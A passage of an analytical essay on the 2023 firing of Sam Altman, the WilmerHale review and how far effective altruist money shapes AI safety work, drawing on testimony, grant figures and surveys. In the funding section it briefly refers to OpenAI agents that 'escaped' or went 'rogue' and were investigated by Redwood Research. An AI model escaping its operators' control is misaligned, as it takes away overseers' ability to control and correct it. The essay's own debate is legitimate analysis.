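Sutskever's memo has serious weaknesses as an account of Altman's conduct. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether he had checked Murati's information with the people it concerned. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported to Murati, or to the head of human resources. He said that doing so "didn't occur to me", that he had fully believed Murati, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

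Sutskever also alleged in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman. Graham says it asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

Murati later testified firsthand to some of what Sutskever had relayed secondhand, including the lawyers' supposed clearance. Altman rejects the accusations. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his reply to a lawyer for Musk who pressed him on testimony that he was dishonest. When Musk's side asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI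 Chat With Musk*.

Although Murati had criticised Altman, she wanted him back after the firing. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever changed sides for a similar reason, to keep the company from being destroyed. Neither said they had stopped believing the complaints, and Murati testified that the problems with Altman continued after he returned.

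The accuracy of the complaints matters a great deal for judging Altman, but less for working out the directors' motives. Even if the directors believed a mistaken report that he was lying to them, they still fired him because they distrusted him.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a new board that still included D'Angelo hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It found that the earlier board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board.

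According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, the directors fired Altman because trust between them and him had broken down. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors expected the firing to ease management problems and did not anticipate the turmoil it caused.

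These findings count against the claim by some investors that effective altruists fired Altman to slow AI down. They came from an investigation that Altman's supporters welcomed, and its conclusion about the motive matches Toner's account. Both sides agree that the directors distrusted Altman, but they disagree about whether the directors were right to.

The review involved 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, which makes it less conclusive. The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that no written report existed. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but another person involved disputed this. Zilis told the court that she was concerned "more than anything else" by her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

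OpenAI also had a commercial reason to deny that safety had been an issue. The summary's denial is too sweeping, given the testimony about skipped or misreported safety reviews. Some of the directors' complaints concerned safety, even if they were mainly complaints about candour.

### What the directors said later

In late November and December 2023, Toner expanded on the board's complaint about Altman's candour. She said the decision to fire him was about the board's ability to supervise the company, a statement Fortune (2023) printed alongside Khosla's complaint about the directors' "religion". She also denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

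She gave more detail on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, saying that two executives had told the directors about "psychological abuse" by Altman and given them evidence (ITPro, *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*). She and McCauley also accused him, in an article for *The Economist*, of creating a "toxic culture of lying" and resisting the board's oversight.

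OpenAI's new directors rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. But *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they agreed with one of the main conclusions of Toner and McCauley's article, that AI needs effective regulation. Khosla and Brian Armstrong could hardly attribute that view to effective altruists on the board, since those directors had left.

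In video testimony that jurors watched in May 2026, Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle the dispute about the firing, because Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

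Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. Firing a chief executive for lying sounds far better than firing him for ideological reasons, especially when the ideology is associated with Sam Bankman-Fried. But Toner's account has stayed much the same since 2023, and Sutskever and Murati support the central part of it. Both ended up on Altman's side, and neither had a reason to protect the movement's reputation.

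### Who blamed effective altruism first

Before the firing, Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI, repeatedly warned Altman that effective altruists had "taken over" the company, according to Hagey. Thiel regarded people who worried about AI safety as a threat to OpenAI's mission. He was making the investors' argument privately before Armstrong or Khosla made it in public.

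The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives feared the press would portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before the firing, this worry led them to exchange private messages in a channel Sutskever could read. Some of their fears were about Toner.

One theory, popular on the forum LessWrong, is that the messages persuaded Sutskever to act because they showed that Altman's side wanted to get rid of Toner. The messages might have affected the timing, but Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had already written his memo at the other directors' request. If the theory is right, hostility to effective altruism helped cause the firing, even though investors blamed the movement for it.

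After the firing, Altman's advisers promoted the same explanation. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* describes video and phone calls between people at Altman's home and supporters including the investor Ron Conway and the crisis manager Chris Lehane. Lehane wanted Altman's side to fight hard on social media, and his version of events was that renegade effective altruists had staged a coup. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi says it is false that effective altruism or AI safety was behind the firing, and that this narrative was spread largely by Altman's allies and by people who hate anyone worried about AI. He is worried about AI himself, but Lehane's role supports his claim about Altman's allies.

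None of this shows that the investors took instructions from Lehane. Marc Andreessen had listed existential risk among his enemies a month earlier, and many people in Silicon Valley were ready to believe the worst of effective altruists after the FTX fraud. Armstrong and Khosla could have reached their conclusion on their own, and Conway's quoted post did not mention effective altruism.

OpenAI's lawyers were still asking about the connection two years later. In the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever to confirm that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother. Sutskever's own lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time. The relationships are real, but none of them involves D'Angelo or Sutskever, and the board could not have fired Altman without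 both men.

### Whether it contributed

Effective altruist beliefs were not the main reason for the firing. Sutskever started the process, Murati supplied most of the evidence, and D'Angelo probably asked for it. Their complaints were about honesty and management. The directors first chose Murati to replace Altman. She had been running OpenAI's technology when it released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so she would have been an odd choice if their main aim was to stop the company releasing products. Emmett Shear, their second interim chief executive, shared some of their fears about AI but expressed interest in continuing to commercialise OpenAI's work.

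The weaker claim that effective altruism contributed to the firing is plausible. The movement had helped put effective altruists on the board. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky, and Toner, who had worked for him, became a director in 2021. Toner and McCauley took OpenAI's charitable mission seriously, and they probably thought a dishonest chief executive was more dangerous at an AI company than at most others. Investors in their seats would have had more to lose, so they might have reacted to the same memo by hiring a lawyer or warning Altman privately.

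How much this mattered depends on what two different directors would have done, which nobody can know. The votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever are some evidence, since neither was an effective altruist and both voted for the firing. Sutskever voted for it even though he owned shares in OpenAI, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

Effective altruism may have had more influence on what happened after the vote than on the vote itself. Sutskever gave in on Monday, when the staff threatened to leave. Toner was willing to contemplate the end of the company and, in Sutskever's recollection, favoured a merger with Anthropic. Someone who believes that the wrong kind of AI company could endanger humanity has more reason to hold out than someone who only distrusts a colleague. But D'Angelo also held out until Tuesday, and he was the only one of the four directors to keep his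 seat.

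## Is AI safety the work of effective altruism?

Only two of the four directors who fired Sam Altman had known ties to effective altruism, but critics kept blaming the movement for much of what was done in the name of AI safety, from California's AI safety bill to Jacob Coxon's resignation. That makes sense only if effective altruism and AI safety are more or less the same thing. Brian Armstrong linked the two by naming them together, Vinod Khosla by treating the fear of extinction as effective altruist doctrine, and David Sacks by tracing the funding.

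### Names and doctrines

Armstrong's phrase "EA, decel, AI safety coup" combined three labels without arguing that they describe the same people. Treating them as the same would count the FTX fraud against everyone who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Many effective altruists work on something other than AI safety, and a donor to global health charities may have no opinion about AI. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, though the foundation calls the sum a one-off surge.

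Khosla offered more of an argument. He said the directors had followed a religion, and he dismissed the catastrophe they supposedly feared as no more likely than an asteroid strike. But even if people feared extinction only because effective altruists had taught them to, that wouldn't show they were wrong.

*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), a blog post from October 2026, took this reasoning to its extreme. It traces the whole field to Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls everyone else who works on AI safety "in effect, a smokescreen" for his circle. The claim has some basis in history. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who helped fund the company, and Elon Musk attended an effective altruist conference in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI. But those people went on to build the technology Yudkowsky wanted to stop, so his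 influence evidently did not determine what they believed. The theory is also impossible to refute, because any researcher from outside the circle counts as part of the smokescreen.

The source of a belief does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real, and an independent researcher would warn of catastrophe with a probability of 80 per cent if it were real and 20 per cent if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 17 per cent. If the warning came instead from a researcher whose job depended on a worried donor, and who would give it with a probability of 95 per cent if the danger were real and 90 per cent if it were not, the estimate should rise only to about 5.3 per cent.

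The second warning provides almost no evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 5 per cent. Even if Sacks could show that donors had paid for every warning, he would have shown only that people should ignore the warnings, and he would still need a separate argument that AI is safe. People should be equally sceptical of reassurance from those who have invested in AI companies.

### What the money can buy

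The argument about money is strongest when it doesn't allege a plot. When Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of groups in November 2025, she estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into existential risk from AI. That figure is already out of date, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone, up from $168 million in 2024. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

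Grantmakers with that much money influence a field by choosing which people and questions to pay for, without having to tell anyone what to conclude. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, leads Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from the foundation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He may well have believed this long before the grant. But a researcher who put the chance at one in a million would be unlikely to start such an organisation, or to get $160 million for it. A field that grows this way will contain more and more people who agree with Irving, even if nobody changes their mind.

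Some people in Washington think this has already happened there. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a researcher on AI and biosecurity who blamed effective altruists' influence for a debate that "skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" The researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding, which is only one person's fear but is what we would expect under a dominant donor.

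AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar complaint from the left. It argues that every other problem looks small if superintelligence might kill everyone, and that funders' spending reflects this priority, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research.

The evidence that research follows grants is mixed. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, money and scientific attention are "systematically out of sync". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, so most of the people who work on it must have other funding or other reasons for doing so. In governance research, the money came before the publications, which fits the critics' account better.

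In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, credits most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who worked out of public view for years. His examples are export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. He considers public argument a small part of the work. If he is right, "propaganda money" poorly describes what the donors paid for, which weakens Sacks's criticism. But his account may also strengthen it, because quiet influence on governments might worry a critic more than advertisements would.

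Critics have since published much larger totals. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes the *New York Post* on a Bull Moose Project report, which claims that a tight network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. These sums almost certainly include money for causes other than AI safety. Since 2014, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, and its AI safety commitments from 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion.

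### How much of the money comes from effective altruists

The movement clearly dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety. The next table uses figures from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that relies partly on best guesses. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own, apparently because it includes a wider range of grants.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
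|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Smaller funders close to effective altruism | $19 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

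Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation are the only funders in the table without close ties to the movement. The others account for about 98 per cent of the giving in 2025 and 85 per cent of the bulletin's forecast for 2026. Some of the money may be counted twice, since these funders also give to one another.

But philanthropists don't pay for all AI safety work. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, roughly estimates 2025 spending at $400 million to $700 million inside the leading AI companies, $100 million to $200 million from governments and $50 million to $100 million in universities. When these are added to the philanthropic total, effective altruists' share of 2025 spending is between 35 and 49 per cent.

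A headcount offers a crude check on the wiki's estimate of company spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a blog post about her column. The wiki's estimate would then imply spending of $1.1 million to $1.9 million per person, which is plausible at companies with very high salaries and computing bills. But neither source defines safety work precisely, so it is unclear whether it includes, for example, an engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers.

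Governments may also spend more than the wiki suggests. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and programmes. If governments had matched philanthropy's total in 2025, effective altruists' share of funding would have been about 29 to 35 per cent.

The share is probably higher for 2026, because Coefficient Giving has grown so fast. If companies, governments and universities spend what the wiki estimates they spent in 2025, the movement's funders will provide 54 to 65 per cent of the total. If everyone else doubles their spending, the share will be 40 to 52 per cent. Roughly half is a reasonable guess. Counting Anthropic's own safety research as effective altruist money would raise the figure, and leaving out Tallinn, on the grounds that he is closer to the rationalists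 than to effective altruism, would lower it slightly.

Providing half of the funding for AI safety justifies Weiss-Blatt's concern about a few donors with great influence, but it does not show that the field would not exist without them. The other half includes research that AI companies pay for themselves.

AI safety is also not an unusually well-funded cause. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023. The bulletin's forecast of about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026 is 12 to 20 per cent of that.

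The source of the donors' money complicates the idea that they want to hold AI back. TNW points out that if the next wave of donations comes from Anthropic and OpenAI shares, a fall in their value would also shrink the budget for watching AI companies. Redwood Research, one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate its escaped agents, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A critic could reasonably object that effective altruists are paying for the inspections, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that companies shouldn't regulate themselves and that governments move too slowly.

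### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers outside the movement can test Khosla's claim that fear of extinction is one of its doctrines. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run four such surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, whose respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. These figures come from the summary in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), which adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

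The wording combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so the answers can't show how many people fear extinction itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 result may therefore reflect a real increase in concern or only the wording of the question. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents also thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

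AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey method, which has changed little between surveys. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered about $50, and 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, replied. Each respondent received a random selection of questions so the team could compare different wordings.

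*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had a low response rate, so worried people may have answered more often than others. A reader commenting under it suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had not opened the survey. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Only about a tenth of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them. The 85 per cent who never replied may still think differently.

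That result is a problem for Khosla's argument. People who have barely thought about superhuman machines are unlikely to have got their views from effective altruism, yet half of them put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent or more. But because they have thought so little about the subject, their estimates are poor forecasts. AI Impacts itself treats the numbers as rough guesses, useful mainly for showing that experts are not confident AI is safe.

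*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. A defender of the field would say that people worry more once they know the arguments. A critic would reply that learning about AI safety mostly means reading what effective altruists and rationalists have written. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot be used to determine which explanation is right.

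The movement seems to attract or produce people who worry more than their colleagues. AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, five times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher median, about 50 per cent, among the audience at a public event at Harvard before the discussion began, and attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend.

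AI Impacts is not wholly independent of the movement either. In the FAQ, Grace acknowledges affiliations with the AI safety community and says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, by which she means that she has no need to please funders. A critic could take the same remark as evidence that donors decide which questions get asked, since surveys of researchers about less dramatic harms may be harder to fund. However, funding a survey does not determine how 1,580 strangers answer it.

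### Hinton, Bengio and Alexander's argument

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that AI safety belongs to effective altruists. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, and neither needed a movement's money or approval. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent, though Alexander quotes him as saying up to 50. Bengio spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). LeCun puts the chance below 0.01 per cent.

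Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree, which shows that expertise does not settle the question. LeCun, who knows as much about neural networks as the other two, sides with Khosla. But if Khosla's explanation were right, Hinton and Bengio must have adopted a religion late in their distinguished careers, and Khosla offers no evidence that they did.

Alexander cites Hinton and Bengio against a different accusation, that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. Sacks suggested something similar when he called the alarm a ploy by the big companies. Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that telling customers your product may kill them would be an incredibly stupid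 plot.

Interviews with researchers qualify the claim that people inside and outside the companies are equally worried. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company staff that it would lead to explosive growth.

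The argument about timing is good evidence against a corporate plot, but some of it supports the critics of effective altruism. Alexander shows that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei went on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and discussed the need for AI companies to cooperate. So he did not invent the danger to sell a product, but he did work out his views in conversation with rationalists and effective altruists, as Weiss-Blatt and Sacks would expect.

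Several people Alexander lists who left AI companies to warn the public, such as Paul Christiano, were also close to the movement. The survey and the Turing Award winners are better evidence that concern about AI extends beyond effective altruists.

By late 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

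### Public worry during the attacks

Polls give no sign that accusing donors of manufacturing the fear of AI has reduced that fear, as might be expected if the accusation were true. In October 2025, shortly before Sacks's post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the *Politico* poll from September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of it.

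It is easier to agree to "a moderate risk" than to "somewhat likely", so the ten-point difference does not measure a rise. Nolan and Forlini write that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. But their article appeared only about a week after the "Americanism" slogan, too soon to judge the campaign's effect.

Johnston cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week that September than in the previous year. Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' calls for a slower pace and the government's attacks came within a few days of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise. The attacks may even have helped to publicise the warnings.

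These polls also seem to weaken Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that most people worry about cheating and jobs instead of extinction. A majority say they fear extinction when a pollster raises it, even if they seldom bring it up themselves. Sacks could take this as a sign that the donors' message persuaded people, but he would still have to separate its effect from that of films, news reports and warnings from the companies' own leaders. The fear also does not amount to hostility to the technology, since 85 per cent of chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

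### AI safety without effective altruism, and against it

Much AI safety work has nothing to do with extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). The five-year limit probably discouraged answers about superintelligence, and an AI-designed weapon could in principle kill everyone, but someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still work on any of these problems.

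Governments have built institutions around this wider idea of safety. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs and which reviews the evidence on advanced AI. Effective altruists have had some influence too. Muehlhauser counts the government institutes among the achievements of people who worked behind the scenes, many of whom had read about AI risk years earlier. But a British minister can want to stop criminals from using AI to attack hospitals without accepting longtermism.

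Some people who fear AI as much as effective altruists do still reject the movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, calls it too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and wants humanists to lead instead. Critics had already accused effective altruists of speeding up AI, but Williams goes further and questions whether they want humans to stay in charge.

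Dan Hendrycks makes a related attack on the same website, warning that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, no matter whose it is, so a strict utilitarian might accept replacing humans with happier and more numerous machines. But not every effective altruist is a utilitarian, and the movement's donors are spending over $1 billion a year on AI safety, much of it to prevent extinction. That spending makes it implausible that the movement as a whole is indifferent to human survival, although it is little evidence of what a few people inside the companies hope for.

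Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Dean Ball had cited the center's funding from Open Philanthropy as evidence of effective altruists' power over AI policy. Despite this funding, Hendrycks publicly accused people with ideas common in the movement of endangering humanity.
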